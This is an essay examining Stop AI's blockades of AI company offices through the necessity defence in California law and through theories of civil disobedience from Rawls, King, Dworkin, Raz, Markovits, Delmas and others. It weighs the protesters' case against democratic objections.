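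Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence, so the judge must have thought some evidence about AI was relevant. It may have been relevant to necessity or, after *Hsiung*, to whether Kaufmyn honestly believed she was acting lawfully. Jurors may not have heard much about extinction, however. In Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, a federal judge had ruled that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

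*Hsiung* could have helped Kaufmyn, because one of the convictions overturned in that case was for the same kind of trespass as hers. Just before he chained the doors, Reichstadter declared that the group had "the right of necessity" to act, which suggests that at least one of them thought the law allowed it. Kirchner, however, had called the sit-in civil disobedience, which implies that he knew it was illegal. People can know that trespass is a crime and still believe that an emergency excuses it. The appeal court accepted this in *Hsiung*, rejecting the prosecutors' argument that nobody could claim both. But Hsiung had a law professor's written opinion, which is much better evidence of an honest mistake than Reichstadter's declaration.

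### Climate activists and the same defence

A climate case from Washington State shows why Russell's testimony can't settle the matter. In January 2016 five activists known as the Delta 5 went on trial for blocking a railway line to protest against oil trains. According to Common Dreams (2016), their judge was the first in the United States to let defendants argue the necessity defence in a climate protest trial. The jury heard all the evidence for the defence, but The Stranger's *The Delta 5 Verdict Is In* reported that the judge refused to let jurors consider that defence just before closing arguments.

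The jury acquitted the five of obstructing the train and convicted them of trespass. One juror reportedly told them, "Thanks for the education." The five got probation and suspended jail terms, and Seattle Weekly reported that four of them also had to pay a $200 fine plus fees.

Judges disagreed more openly about the "valve turners", activists who shut off oil pipelines in several states in 2016. Courts in Washington, North Dakota and Montana refused them the necessity defence, while Minnesota's courts allowed it, according to Common Dreams (2018). The Minnesota defendants were acquitted before they could use it. A higher court in Washington later threw out the conviction of one valve turner, Ken Ward, because the trial judge had refused him the defence. Another Washington activist was allowed to argue necessity, but the jury still convicted him, according to the blog How to Save the World.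 He was sentenced to 60 days, nearly all of which he could serve as community service.

The valve turners had a stronger argument than Stop AI that their protest directly affected what they opposed, because closing a valve stops oil from flowing through a pipeline. Chaining an office door has no comparable effect on AI. Stop AI alleges a greater harm than the valve turners did, but that harm is less certain.

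Protesters occasionally win in court. In December 2025 a Massachusetts judge accepted a necessity defence from four people who had occupied the lobby of the weapons maker L3Harris (Mottern, 2025, *L3Harris Protesters Found Innocent of Law-Breaking*). The judge had first reduced the charges from criminal to civil offences (Common Dreams, *Protesters vs Military Capitalism*), so the four no longer faced a criminal conviction when the judge heard their defence. The decision does not bind California's courts.

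### What a verdict says about right and wrong

Kaufmyn's conviction shows that jurors believed she had done what the four laws forbid, which she had more or less admitted. Jurors promise to apply the law as the judge explains it, so a juror can admire a defendant, agree with her about AI and still vote to convict. Both sides probably read too much into the verdict. The District Attorney treated it as a rejection of dangerous protest, and Kaufmyn said it made her "disappointed in humans".

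Even if the jury did consider necessity, its verdict would not show what jurors thought about the risk of extinction, because the defence fails if any one element is missing. Jurors might have believed that AI could kill everyone and still have decided that the danger was not immediate, or that a lawful protest was possible. Acquittals can be just as uninformative. The Minnesota valve turners were acquitted without anyone ruling on whether climate change justified their actions.

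California's judges do not claim to settle the moral question either. The *Hsiung* court quoted a passage from *Weller* about the Boston Tea Party, the Underground Railroad and the civil rights marches. In it, the judge accepted that history may come to see unlawful acts as justified. Until then, the judge wrote, people who defy the law must be ready to bear the short-term consequences. On this view, a court can be legally correct to punish someone who did the right thing.

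The legal test is still a useful guide to the moral argument. Someone defending a blockade on moral grounds may not need to prove an emergency in the courts' narrow sense, but they will have to explain why lawful protest was not enough and how the blockade would help.

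## Do the blockades meet Rawls's conditions?

Stop AI's blockade of February 2025 mostly fits John Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, but it has trouble meeting his conditions for justified civil disobedience. Rawls thought protesters should break the law only over injustices that nearly everyone can recognise, but people who have studied AI for decades disagree about whether it will kill anyone. Rawls allowed exceptions, and a protester who thinks humanity may have three years left has some claim to one.

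Rawls, an American political philosopher, set out his account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for a "nearly just" society, a democracy that mostly lives up to its principles but still commits some serious injustices. He saw no difficulty in the case of a tyranny, which people may resist, and not only by nonviolent means. In a democracy, the duty to comply with laws passed by a legitimate majority conflicts with the duty to oppose injustice. Stop AI's members seem to accept that they live in roughly this kind of society, since they ask its government to act, so it is fair to judge them by Rawls's theory.

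### Rawls's definition and conditions

In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from the book, Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political act that breaks the law, usually to change a law or a government policy. A public act is done openly and with fair notice. A political act appeals to principles of justice that the community already shares, not to religion, private morality or self-interest alone.

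Rawls compares civil disobedience to a speech in which protesters tell the majority that, in their considered view, it is violating its own principles. Much of his definition follows from this comparison. For example, he excludes violence because hurting people is incompatible with addressing them, not because he rejects all use of force.

Rawls also places civil disobedience within "fidelity to law", though at its outer edge. Protesters break one law but show respect for the legal system as a whole by acting openly, avoiding violence and accepting the legal consequences. The majority has more reason to believe that protesters are acting from conscience if they accept punishment than if they only say so.

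An act can fit the definition and still be wrong, so Rawls adds three conditions for justification:

1. The protest should be about a substantial and clear injustice, preferably a serious violation of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, or a blatant denial of equal opportunity.
2. People should already have made normal political appeals in good faith, without success.
3. If many groups have equally good cases, they may need to limit how much they disobey, because serious disorder could damage the just constitution that they all have a duty to support.

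According to Rawls, a group that meets all three conditions has a right to disobey, though harm to innocent third parties can limit that right. The group should then ask whether using the right would be prudent. An act that the public misunderstands, or that only provokes harsh retaliation, may be within the protesters' rights and still be a mistake.

Rawls calls his conditions presumptions and warns against expecting precise principles that decide actual cases. A blockade that fails one of them is not automatically wrong, but its defenders need to explain why it was justified anyway.

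### Is a blockade a way of addressing the public?

The February blockade easily meets most of the definition. The protesters chained OpenAI's doors in the afternoon, in front of reporters, and nobody was hurt. They also gave fair notice, although their mixed announcements made it less clear. They did not object to the trespass law they broke, but Rawls says people may break trespass laws to present their case when they cannot disobey the policy they oppose.

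Their motives were also political in Rawls's sense. According to KQED, Reichstadter said just before he locked the doors that people had a right to protect their own lives and those of the people they love. This was more than self-interest, because he thinks the danger threatens everybody, including OpenAI's staff, and not only his family.

A more serious objection is that Rawls's civil disobedience aims to change what a government does, and OpenAI is not a government. Stop AI can answer that its demands were for the US government, which permits companies to build AGI and could withdraw that permission. The protesters were disputing a public policy at the site of a private company that was taking advantage of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters, which were also private businesses, among its standard examples of civil disobedience. The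 law often actively supported segregation, whereas it merely doesn't prohibit building AGI. But letting one group endanger everyone else is still a government decision that citizens can reasonably protest.

Obstruction is harder to reconcile with Rawls's definition, since he describes civil disobedience as "clearly distinct from militant action and obstruction". He writes that it may warn people but must not itself be a threat, and that interfering with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the message. Kirchner told the crowd in February that the group would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system", according to KQED. If protesters could stop the work by blocking a door, they would not need to persuade the majority.

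The blockade avoided this objection only because a chain on a closed office could do little except get attention. Reichstadter later said that the group's blockades had been noticed around the world. If Stop AI had barricaded the offices day after day, as it originally planned, the blockade would have fitted Rawls's definition less well, because the group would have been forcing a change instead of arguing for one. Rawls calls forcing change in this way militant action. He accepts that it is sometimes justified, but he associates it with people who have given up on the majority's sense of justice, and Stop AI was still appealing to that sense of justice.

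Martin Luther King Jr. was much more comfortable with pressure. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), he replied to eight clergymen who had called his campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, "unwise and untimely". He explained that nonviolent direct action tries to create so much tension that a community which has refused to negotiate must face the issue, and he compared this to Socrates provoking people into giving up their comfortable half-truths. He also wanted to hurt trade, and the campaigners chose the Easter season because it was the busiest shopping period after Christmas and they expected the protests to stop people buying from the city's merchants.

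Rawls cites King's letter as expressing a view similar to his own. A definition that excluded King's campaign would be far too strict, so Rawls can hardly have meant to exclude all pressure on private businesses. But King's example only partly supports chaining a door shut, because a chain takes away other people's freedom, whereas customers who boycott a shop are using their own. King also wanted the pressure to lead to negotiations, in which the merchants would still have a say.

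### Is a disputed risk a clear injustice?

Rawls's first condition is the hardest for the blockade to meet. He prefers protests about basic liberties because violations of them are often obvious. If the law bars some citizens from voting, people can see the wrong without studying the law's effects. But to judge questions of economic policy, such as whether a tax system is fair, people have to rely on theory, statistics and hunches, and their own interests easily distort the answer. Rawls therefore thought that protesters should not normally break the law over taxes.

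The danger from AI is more like the tax system than the vote in this respect. Stop AI's notice for the February event gave a 19 per cent chance that AGI would cause human extinction, which it attributed to a poll of 2,700 researchers. It also quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the risk at 99.99 per cent. The notice listed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50 per cent, while KQED reported that the group's members often cited him as saying 20 per cent. These figures are judgements about machines that nobody has built yet, and a voter has no easy way to check them.

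Stop AI's supporters can reply that imposing the risk is itself the injustice, whether or not anyone eventually dies. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said at a press conference on the morning of Kaufmyn's trial that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", as Gazetteer SF reported. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty, whether the gun has six chambers or ten. On this view, the companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, most of whom have no vote in the country where the companies are based.

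This reply also brings the complaint closer to the injustices that Rawls had in mind, because people who die lose all their liberties. Rawls particularly favours protests against wrongs that prevent a society from correcting its other wrongs, and after extinction no wrongs could be corrected.

But people often impose small risks of death on others without asking, as drivers do to pedestrians and airlines do to anyone who lives under a flight path. Most of us accept this because the risks are small and the benefits are widely shared. A risk becomes unjust when it is too large for its benefits, or when the people who bear it are not the ones who gain. So the size of the risk matters, and people dispute it. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, OpenAI would be in much the same position as an airline, but at one in ten, Krueger's comparison would be about right.

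Company leaders have made the complaint clearer than any argument about consent has. When Sam Altman says that the worst case is "lights out for all of us", voters can see that he has something to justify, even if they don't understand machine learning. Rawls's example of the tax system is different, because finance ministers do not usually warn that their own policies could be catastrophic. Altman's admission shows that the companies are taking a serious risk, but not that the risk is too high to be worth taking, so I think the first condition is partly met.

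One could also reject the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls's focus on justice may be too narrow, because other values, such as security or privacy, can also give people good reasons to disobey. Preventing a catastrophe seems a good enough reason to protest whether or not we call the catastrophe an injustice. However, this argument criticizes Rawls's condition rather than showing that the blockades meet it. Ronald Dworkin and later critics also departed from his theory.

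### Was the blockade a last resort?

Rawls calls civil disobedience a last resort, but he does not require protesters to exhaust every lawful option, which would be impossible because in a free society they can always give another speech. It is enough that earlier appeals have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether even this condition is too strict, since there may always be a new administration to appeal to.

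Stop AI's founders started the group in 2024 and were blockading OpenAI by that autumn. The group also held lawful demonstrations, including one six weeks before it chained the doors. Other campaigners had been making similar appeals for longer, and it would be unreasonable to require each new group to repeat them before breaking the law. Even so, a few years is a short time in which to conclude that lawful appeals will not work in a democracy.

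Another campaigner's account makes that conclusion harder to defend. Connor Leahy runs the US branch of ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers about superintelligence. In August 2026, a year and a half after the blockade, he told Democracy Now! that most people he spoke to in Congress had not heard about these issues and were often very concerned when they did. They could not have rejected a complaint they had never heard, and those who became concerned were not immovable. Legislators are still considering bills to regulate AI. Few of these bills come close to the permanent ban that Stop AI wants, but Rawls does not say that a minority may break the law whenever the majority offers it a compromise.

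Stop AI could answer that this ignorance is a kind of apathy. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. If many members of Congress had still not noticed three years later, polite warnings were not working well, and a blockade might at least make the news. I find this a fairly persuasive reason for louder protest, but a less persuasive one for illegal protest, because Leahy was getting lawmakers' attention by making appointments with them.

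The protesters have a better argument from urgency. Rawls accepts that some cases are so extreme that people need not try lawful means first. He writes that if a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, nobody could expect the minority to respond with ordinary politics. Extinction is worse than a ban on a religion, but the severity of the harm is only part of what makes Rawls's example extreme. The majority has also shown open hostility to the minority, so there is little point in appealing to its better nature, whereas no legislature has shown that kind of hostility to the human race.

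Rawls recognises elsewhere that there may not be time for an appeal. He says that a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil order while waiting for a higher authority to hear one. Similarly, if a ban would take ten years of lobbying and the world has three, lobbying alone isn't a real alternative. If Kaufmyn was right that extinction might be one to three years away, she could skip some of the steps that a tax protester should take, but not all of them. Letters to Congress take no longer than blockades, and her group could do both. The short deadline also weakens the case for the blockade, because it works mainly by changing public opinion, which may take years.

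### King's four steps

King gave a fuller account than Rawls of what should come before lawbreaking. He said a nonviolent campaign has four basic steps: campaigners collect the facts to find out whether there is an injustice, negotiate, go through what he called self-purification, and only then take direct action.

His campaign in Birmingham had done all of this. Black leaders negotiated with the city's merchants, who promised to take down humiliating racial signs from their shops. In return, the local movement agreed to suspend its demonstrations, but the signs stayed up. The campaigners then held workshops on nonviolence, where they repeatedly asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back and endure jail. They also postponed their protests until after the run-off in a mayoral election, so that nobody could use the demonstrations to cloud the issues.

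Stop AI took the first step, though carelessly in places. It relied on published warnings from well-known researchers, but also told people that someone had killed Suchir Balaji, which the evidence did not establish.

There is no sign that the group negotiated with OpenAI before chaining the doors. Its demand that the company close also left little to negotiate about, whereas a Birmingham merchant could take down a segregation sign and keep selling shoes. Talks might well have failed anyway. When Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic later in 2025 and asked to meet Dario Amodei, he got no response in 30 days, Gazetteer SF reported.

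AI protesters seem most likely to neglect the third step, because it looks like a private spiritual matter. Stop AI renounced violence in writing, and the people at the doors in February 2025 kept to that. In November 2025, the group announced that Kirchner had assaulted another member. According to KQED, it said it feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. This happened nine months after the blockade and does not make the blockade violent, but it shows why King wanted people to test themselves before protesting. Someone who believes that everyone they love will soon die is under great strain, and a written promise of nonviolence does little to prepare them for it.

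King's letter also contains the best-known argument against waiting. He wrote that he had heard "Wait!" for years and that it had almost always meant "Never". AI protesters could say the same about companies that promise to slow down when their rivals do. But King was writing after what he counted as more than 340 years of injustice, a broken agreement and several postponements. His argument is a good reply to people who want protesters to wait for ever, but it is weaker against those who wonder whether Stop AI waited at all.

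### Too many protesters, and too little clarity

Rawls's third condition is the easiest for the blockades to meet. He worried about what would happen if many groups with good cases all broke the law at once, though he thought this would rarely happen.

Stop AI is not the only group engaging in civil disobedience. Students with a different complaint held the Washington sit-in in August 2026. In July 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted seven pro-Palestinian protesters of several misdemeanours for blocking the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, but the felony charges ended in a mistrial (David, *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail*, 2026). Still, a few dozen arrests over AI in two years do not endanger the US constitution.

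Rawls writes that an injured minority is tempted to think its claims are as strong as anyone else's, so it is often wise to presume that all the groups' claims are equally good, even when they are not. Stop AI might find this advice hard to accept, because a person who fears extinction will naturally reply that no other cause is as important. That person may be right. But the people on the bridge were also protesting about mass death, and a city would be hard to live in if every group acted on its own ranking of causes.

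When several groups protest at once, each protest can also be harder to understand. Stop AI had this problem even when it protested alone, because it mixed Balaji's death into its February demands. Rawls says that protesters must take care that the public understands them, so Stop AI would have been more prudent to protest about one thing at a time.

The blockade did avoid the other danger Rawls mentions, harsh retaliation. Fourteen days in jail is unpleasant for a retired teacher, but it isn't a crackdown. The public was mostly indifferent. Gazetteer SF wrote in 2026 that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco and that its events were usually poorly attended. Only one news outlet attended a press conference, which casts doubt on Reichstadter's claim of worldwide attention.

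### Pleading necessity and accepting the penalty

Rawls and King both expect lawbreakers to accept the legal consequences. King wrote that people who break an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the ...". He thought that someone who goes to jail to arouse the community's conscience shows the highest respect for law. On the morning of her trial, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences", but her lawyer was planning to argue necessity, a defense that would spare her any penalty if it succeeded.

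In a note to his definition, Rawls explicitly allows protesters to contest the charge in court. They need not agree that they deserve punishment, but they must be willing to undergo the legal consequences. Kaufmyn showed clear fidelity to law by standing trial and going to jail when she lost. Kirchner missed his hearing and disappeared. Whatever his reasons, he did not face the legal consequences in the way Rawls and King expect.

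The necessity plea raises another difficulty, because a protester who makes it claims that the law permits or excuses the act, while Rawls's protesters believe they are breaking the law. Rawls distinguishes them from people who break a law only to get a court to rule on it, and who would stop if the ruling went against them. Stop AI's members continued after a conviction. A jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026, and Reichstadter was handcuffed for blocking Anthropic's doors that November, so his protests clearly didn't depend on the courts' approval.

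Relying on the necessity defence to keep blockading would be more troubling than pleading it once. In 2024 one of Stop AI's organisers suggested that success in court might leave the group legally free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances. Protesters would then have faced almost no risk of punishment, and accepting arrest would no longer have given the public much evidence of their sincerity. Rawls imagines a legal system that excuses anyone who sincerely believes a law is unjust. He thinks it might work among very honest people who trusted each other, but would probably be unstable in the world as it is. California's necessity defence is much narrower than the excuse Rawls imagines.

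Rawls preferred that courts convict such protesters, but he thought judges should reduce or sometimes suspend their sentences in light of the civil character of the act. Kaufmyn's sentence of 14 days, out of a possible year, came fairly close to this, whatever the judge's reasons were. She used the sentence as King recommended, telling reporters she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm", according to International Business Times UK.

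King was arrested for parading without a permit. He had no objection to permits as such, but he objected to Birmingham using the permit law to preserve segregation and deny people their right to protest. Kaufmyn can't make that objection to trespass law, which left her free to protest on the pavement.

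## What do later theories permit that Rawls does not?

Most philosophers who have written about civil disobedience since Rawls would allow more of it than he did. Several would accept a short blockade of an AI company as a way to make people listen, even while experts disagree about the danger. Fewer would let protesters obstruct a company until it closed if the public had heard their case and rejected it. Ronald Dworkin explained why in an essay about the protests against nuclear missiles, which are the closest precedent for the AI protests.

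### Dworkin on the missile protests

Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, published "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He first gave it as a talk to German Social Democrats in Bonn in 1983, when NATO was about to station new American missiles in Western Europe and protesters were blocking the way into military bases. Like Stop AI, the protesters feared that a lawful activity could end in mass death, while others thought stopping it would be more dangerous.

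Dworkin wanted a theory that people could use without first agreeing about nuclear missiles, so he classified protests by the protesters' convictions. Disobedience is integrity-based when the law demands something that a person's conscience forbids, as when northerners before the American Civil War refused to help return people who had escaped from slavery. It is justice-based when protesters think the majority is wronging some group, as civil rights marchers did. It is policy-based when they think a policy is foolish or dangerous for everybody, including the majority that supports it. Dworkin thought the missile protests were mainly policy-based.

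He also distinguished persuasive from non-persuasive protest. Persuasive protest makes the majority listen to arguments, in the hope that it will change its mind. Non-persuasive protest makes a policy more burdensome to pursue, for instance by disrupting traffic, in the hope that the majority will drop the policy even though it still thinks it is right.

People who break the law to keep their integrity have the most urgent case for disobedience. If the law orders someone to hand over a fugitive today, they can't wait for the next election, because obeying even once would mean doing wrong. Stop AI's members can't claim this kind of urgency, because nobody orders them to build AI.

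Dworkin argues that people protesting against injustice should try ordinary politics first, but may break the law if that fails. When persuasion is hopeless, they may make the unjust programme harder or more expensive to continue, as long as they stay nonviolent and have a reasonable chance of success without making matters worse. His reason is that a majority has no right to oppress people, so protesters who force it to stop take away nothing it was entitled to.

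Majority rule exists largely to decide what is in the common interest, so policy-based protesters who make a policy harder to pursue merely because they think it unwise are overruling everyone else on that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dworkin among the writers who have raised the charge of political "blackmail". Persuasion is easier to defend, since it leaves the decision with the majority. But Dworkin doubted that sitting in a road helped anyone to understand a subject as complicated as nuclear deterrence.

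### Is stopping AI a matter of justice or policy?

Stop AI's complaint seems to be about policy, because extinction would kill the majority along with everyone else. People who want AI development to continue need not despise any minority. They may think that the risk is small, or that China would build the technology anyway. Dworkin wanted voters to settle questions like these.

The complaint is also partly about justice, if imposing the risk without people's consent is itself a wrong. Elected governments had agreed to station the missiles, whereas no legislature ever voted to build superintelligence, so protesters who obstruct OpenAI are not defying a majority's decision as clearly as the protesters at the bases were.

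The company's defenders can answer that legislators who know about a risk and do nothing about it have, in a sense, made a decision. But this assumes that legislators know about the risk, and Connor Leahy found in 2026 that most of the people he spoke to in Congress did not.

Some critics reject Dworkin's distinction altogether. Robert Goodin called it flimsy and arbitrary, and thought that people should use civil disobedience to pursue the common good, including better climate policies. The philosopher Richard Norman wrote a reply to Dworkin, also called *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest* (1986). He shared Dworkin's aim of judging protests by the protesters' convictions, but thought disobedience over the missiles was easier to justify than Dworkin did, and took up Dworkin's challenge to show how a working theory could accept it.

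AI is a good example for the critics. The injustice depends on the size of the risk, so we can't say which kind of protest Stop AI is holding without first deciding roughly how dangerous AI is, which is the sort of argument Dworkin had hoped to avoid.

On Dworkin's view, the February 2025 blockade is defensible as persuasion, but not very strongly, because locking a door does little to explain why AI might be dangerous. The daily barricades that Stop AI once planned would be justified only if building AGI is a serious injustice and persuasion has no real prospect of ending it.

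### Is there a right to disobey?

The Oxford legal philosopher Joseph Raz considered whether protesters have a right to disobey even if they are wrong about the issue. Rights usually protect people even when they are wrong, as freedom of speech protects foolish speeches. A right to civil disobedience would likewise have to cover causes one opposes, so anyone who claimed it for Stop AI would have to grant it to people blocking a vaccine factory.

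Raz thought that people have a right to civil disobedience under an illiberal government that denies them a proper part in politics. In a liberal state the law already protects their right to take part, so they can't use that right to justify breaking the law. He still allowed that individual acts of disobedience in a liberal state could be justified, but only if the protesters were right about their cause and not merely sincere.

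For Raz, an AI blockade is justified only if AI is dangerous enough and the blockade does enough to reduce the danger. The standard is reasonable, but it doesn't help people agree about the blockade if they disagree about the danger.

David Lefkowitz objects that losing a political argument is partly luck. Legislators have to cut debates short to decide anything, and the losing minority might have won with more money or time. He concludes that the right to take part in politics includes a right to keep contesting a decision after it is made, through suitably restrained disobedience. Bertrand Russell had similarly complained that the people who control the media give unpopular views little chance unless their supporters do something sensational.

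These points have some force against a company that can afford a lobbying office in Washington. Someone who agrees with Raz could reply that the remedy for unequal political spending is to limit it. A general right to obstruct would also help wealthy causes, whose supporters can more easily pay the fines.

Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, starts from conscience rather than political participation. Some lawyers would excuse certain conscientious objectors because their convictions are deep. Brownlee argues that this excuse applies more readily to nonviolent climate activists who break the law openly than to private objectors who avoid attention, because the activists give more evidence of sincerity by letting other people see them and accepting the risks of holding to their beliefs.

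Wynd Kaufmyn, who acted openly and went to jail for it, would be a good candidate for this excuse. It would imply that she had deep and sincere reasons for thinking she had acted rightly, but not that she had. Brownlee also proposes a broader necessity defence than California's, for reasonable and restrained responses to threats against people's basic needs. Survival is a basic need, but it would still be doubtful whether a blockade does anything to protect it.

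One worry about Brownlee's right to object is that it would also protect people who are deeply convinced of nonsense. Her supporters can answer that an excuse does not make the act legal. The police can still arrest the protesters and remove them from the door, and the court only hears their reasons before deciding what to do with them.

Brownlee's account justifies sitting beside a door more easily than blocking it with a chain. In her earlier work, she held that civil disobedience should persuade people, not coerce them. A person who sits by a door with a sign is mostly trying to persuade, but a chain stops people from entering whether or not they are persuaded.

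### Forcing a debate

*Democratic Disobedience* (Markovits 2005) offers AI protesters a way around Dworkin's objection. Markovits agrees that a democracy may decide to deploy missiles or go to war without violating anyone's fundamental rights, but he argues that citizens may sometimes disobey anyway, because the democracy may never really have made the decision.

Markovits argues that people may break the law to make their country consider a question that its democratic institutions have kept off the agenda. Every democracy needs parties, procedures and settled habits to avoid reopening every question every day, but these sometimes keep a question from coming up at all. He calls the result a democratic deficit. Typically, a policy has significant public support, but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it, and lawful protest changes none of this.

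Markovits allows protesters to use some coercion to try to make the public reconsider a policy, but not to force it to change the policy. The justification ends once a proper debate has taken place, even if the country decides to keep the policy.

Markovits illustrates this with Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In the early 1960s its leaders rejected civil disobedience because they thought it undemocratic to force a minority's view on the government. Markovits thinks this was a mistake, because nuclear policy had never had a proper public debate. In the 1980s the campaign accepted disobedience and helped to start that debate. The Labour Party adopted unilateral disarmament for the 1983 election and lost badly, and the missiles arrived. But the Conservative government now felt it had to defend its policy in public, which Markovits counts as a kind of success.

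Stop AI had a fairly good case in February 2025 that there was a democratic deficit. Neither major American party proposed to ban AGI, and many members of Congress had apparently never heard the argument for a ban. But newspapers had been reporting warnings about extinction since at least 2023, which weakens the case. It is also unclear whether a permanent ban had the significant public support that Markovits requires.

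By November 2026, when police arrested people at Anthropic's doors, the claim had weakened further. Legislators were considering bills to regulate AI, and the industry's own employees had petitioned Washington about it. A protester could fairly say that the debate had only begun. But if Congress seriously debated a ban and rejected it, Stop AI would have suffered a political defeat, which Markovits does not think is enough on its own to justify breaking the law.

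The students who occupied OpenAI's lobby building in Washington fit Markovits's theory better than Stop AI does. They complained that technology companies were buying elections, which is a complaint about how the country makes decisions, while Stop AI wants one particular decision. Markovits accepts that protesters usually care more about the outcome than about the debate, as most opponents of the Vietnam War did, but he warns that a movement that insists on its outcome can lose its democratic justification. His example is Arthur Scargill, who led the British miners' strike of 1984–85 without allowing his own union to vote on it.

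One difficulty with the theory is that almost every losing side believes nobody listened to it. Markovits admits that diagnosing a deficit is imprecise, but points out that so is identifying a serious violation of rights. A greater difficulty for Stop AI is that people who expect extinction within a few years are unlikely to stop protesting once Congress has voted. Civil rights protesters did not have to stop even if white voters openly endorsed segregation, because no majority was entitled to impose it. To claim the same freedom, AI protesters would have to show that the companies are violating people's rights, which reopens the argument about how large the risk is.

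William Smith also defends disobedience as a contribution to public debate. His most distinctive proposal is that the police should cooperate with civilly disobedient protesters where possible and help them express their grievance effectively. The police and protesters might, for example, agree in advance on how arrests will take place.

In February 2025, officers offered Stop AI the pavement, where they could protest lawfully instead. Smith's approach might have let the protesters sit at the closed office for an agreed time, though the police would still have had good reason to cut the chain at once.

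### Beyond civility

Robin Celikates would call the blockades civil. On his radical-democratic account, protesters can cause massive disruption, destroy property or use restrained force in self-defence and still be civilly disobedient, as long as they do not fight like an army. He distrusts any fixed line between violence and nonviolence, because powerful people often decide where to draw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who declare a peaceful protest a riot. Kaufmyn's conviction for refusing to disperse at a riot looks similar.

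Radical democrats such as Celikates see disobedience as a way for people to exercise political power themselves, particularly people excluded from ordinary politics. On this view, even a blockade that changes no policy can have some democratic value. Critics can answer that a few activists exercising power this way do not give any to the millions who did not take part. The blockaders might respond that they are inviting others to join a dispute, not governing on their behalf. That describes a sit-in much better than an attempt to shut a company down.

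A definition this wide also has a drawback for AI protesters. Stop AI promises nonviolence and wants the public to believe it, so it gains little from the label "civil disobedience" if that label could also cover people who destroy a data centre.

In *A Duty to Resist*, Delmas (2018) keeps the narrower meaning of "civil" but argues that uncivil acts can sometimes be justified too. She grants that civility can work, as when the Freedom Riders, who defied bus segregation in the American South in 1961, helped persuade the government and part of the public that change was necessary. But other principled disobedience is secret, evasive, offensive or violent, and Delmas thinks it better to assess such acts openly than to stretch "civil" to cover every protest one approves of.

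Delmas argues that when a society is unjust, people can be required to resist by the same duties to others that philosophers often give as reasons to obey the law, such as supporting justice, doing our fair share and helping people in danger. Bertram, who praises her book in *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018), notes that Rawls's view, by contrast, assumes a nearly just society.

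The duty to help people in danger applies most naturally to AI. If the companies are about to kill everyone, people who can prevent it without unreasonable sacrifice should presumably do so. But the duty requires doing something that helps. A passer-by who sees a child drowning has to pull the child out or call someone who can. Stop AI's defenders would therefore need to show that a blockade makes the disaster less likely.

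Delmas's theory matters more for what a frightened person might do next than for the blockades, which were mostly civil. In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, Lai argues that anyone who thinks civil disobedience is ever justified should accept that uncivil disobedience sometimes is too. Lai denies that openness, nonviolence and acceptance of punishment give civil disobedience a special moral status.

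However, those features protect other people from a protester who is mistaken. Critics can object to an announced sit-in and the police can intervene, but nobody has that chance when a secret saboteur has misjudged the risk from AI. Baatz concludes in *Resistance against climate injustice beyond civil disobedience?* that most uncivil resistance is unjustified, even though climate change involves great injustice. Delmas's defenders can reply that she claims only that such resistance is sometimes justified, and that each act needs its own defence. A saboteur who acted on a disputed forecast of extinction would find that defence particularly difficult to make.

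### The democratic objection

The most common objection to civil disobedience in a democracy is that a few people impose their opinion on everyone else. Citizens disagree about whether AI will kill anyone, and they normally deal with disagreements by arguing, voting and accepting the result until they can win the next vote. People who chain a company's doors give their own view more weight than their neighbours' views. If they managed to close OpenAI, millions of people who do not share their fear would lose products they use, without having any say.

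In *Direct Action*, Randle (2002) adds the charge of special pleading. He knew both accusations well, having served a year in prison for helping to organise an attempted occupation of an American airbase in England. If campaigners claim a right to obstruct AI companies, it seems they must either deny the same right to anti-abortion activists and the far right, which would be hypocritical, or grant it and let shows of strength in the streets decide public questions.

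Randle answers that campaigners must grant their opponents the same right to judge for themselves whether to obey a law, though campaigners can still argue that their opponents have judged badly. He adds that the penalties deter most people from breaking the law, which is a fair reply as long as the penalties remain. He worries more that governments may respond to direct action by restricting everybody's freedom to protest, as he thinks Britain partly did in the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act of 1994, and that opponents may copy the tactic without staying nonviolent.

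The AI protesters' best reply to the democratic objection is that the companies are already doing what the protesters are accused of. A few unelected executives are imposing their own view of a disputed risk on everyone else, and they have far more power to do so than four people blocking a doorway.

The comparison is imperfect because the companies act within the law, and elected legislators can change the law. Businesses also regularly transform people's lives without asking them. Nobody voted for the smartphone, for example, and a country that held a referendum on every new product would have few new products.

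But people can usually undo a bad decision about a product or a law, whereas they can't vote again after extinction. Democracy depends on the losing side being able to try again later, so there is a democratic reason to take special care over any decision that could leave no voters. A mistaken pause would be easier to correct. Some people might die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped discover, but the survivors could change the policy.

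This is a strong argument for public control of AI, but a weaker one for control by protesters, who have no more of a mandate than the companies do. If the trouble is that nobody voted, the remedy is for legislators to debate and decide the question. That supports breaking the law to bring about a debate, within the limits Markovits sets, but not closing the companies regardless of what voters say.

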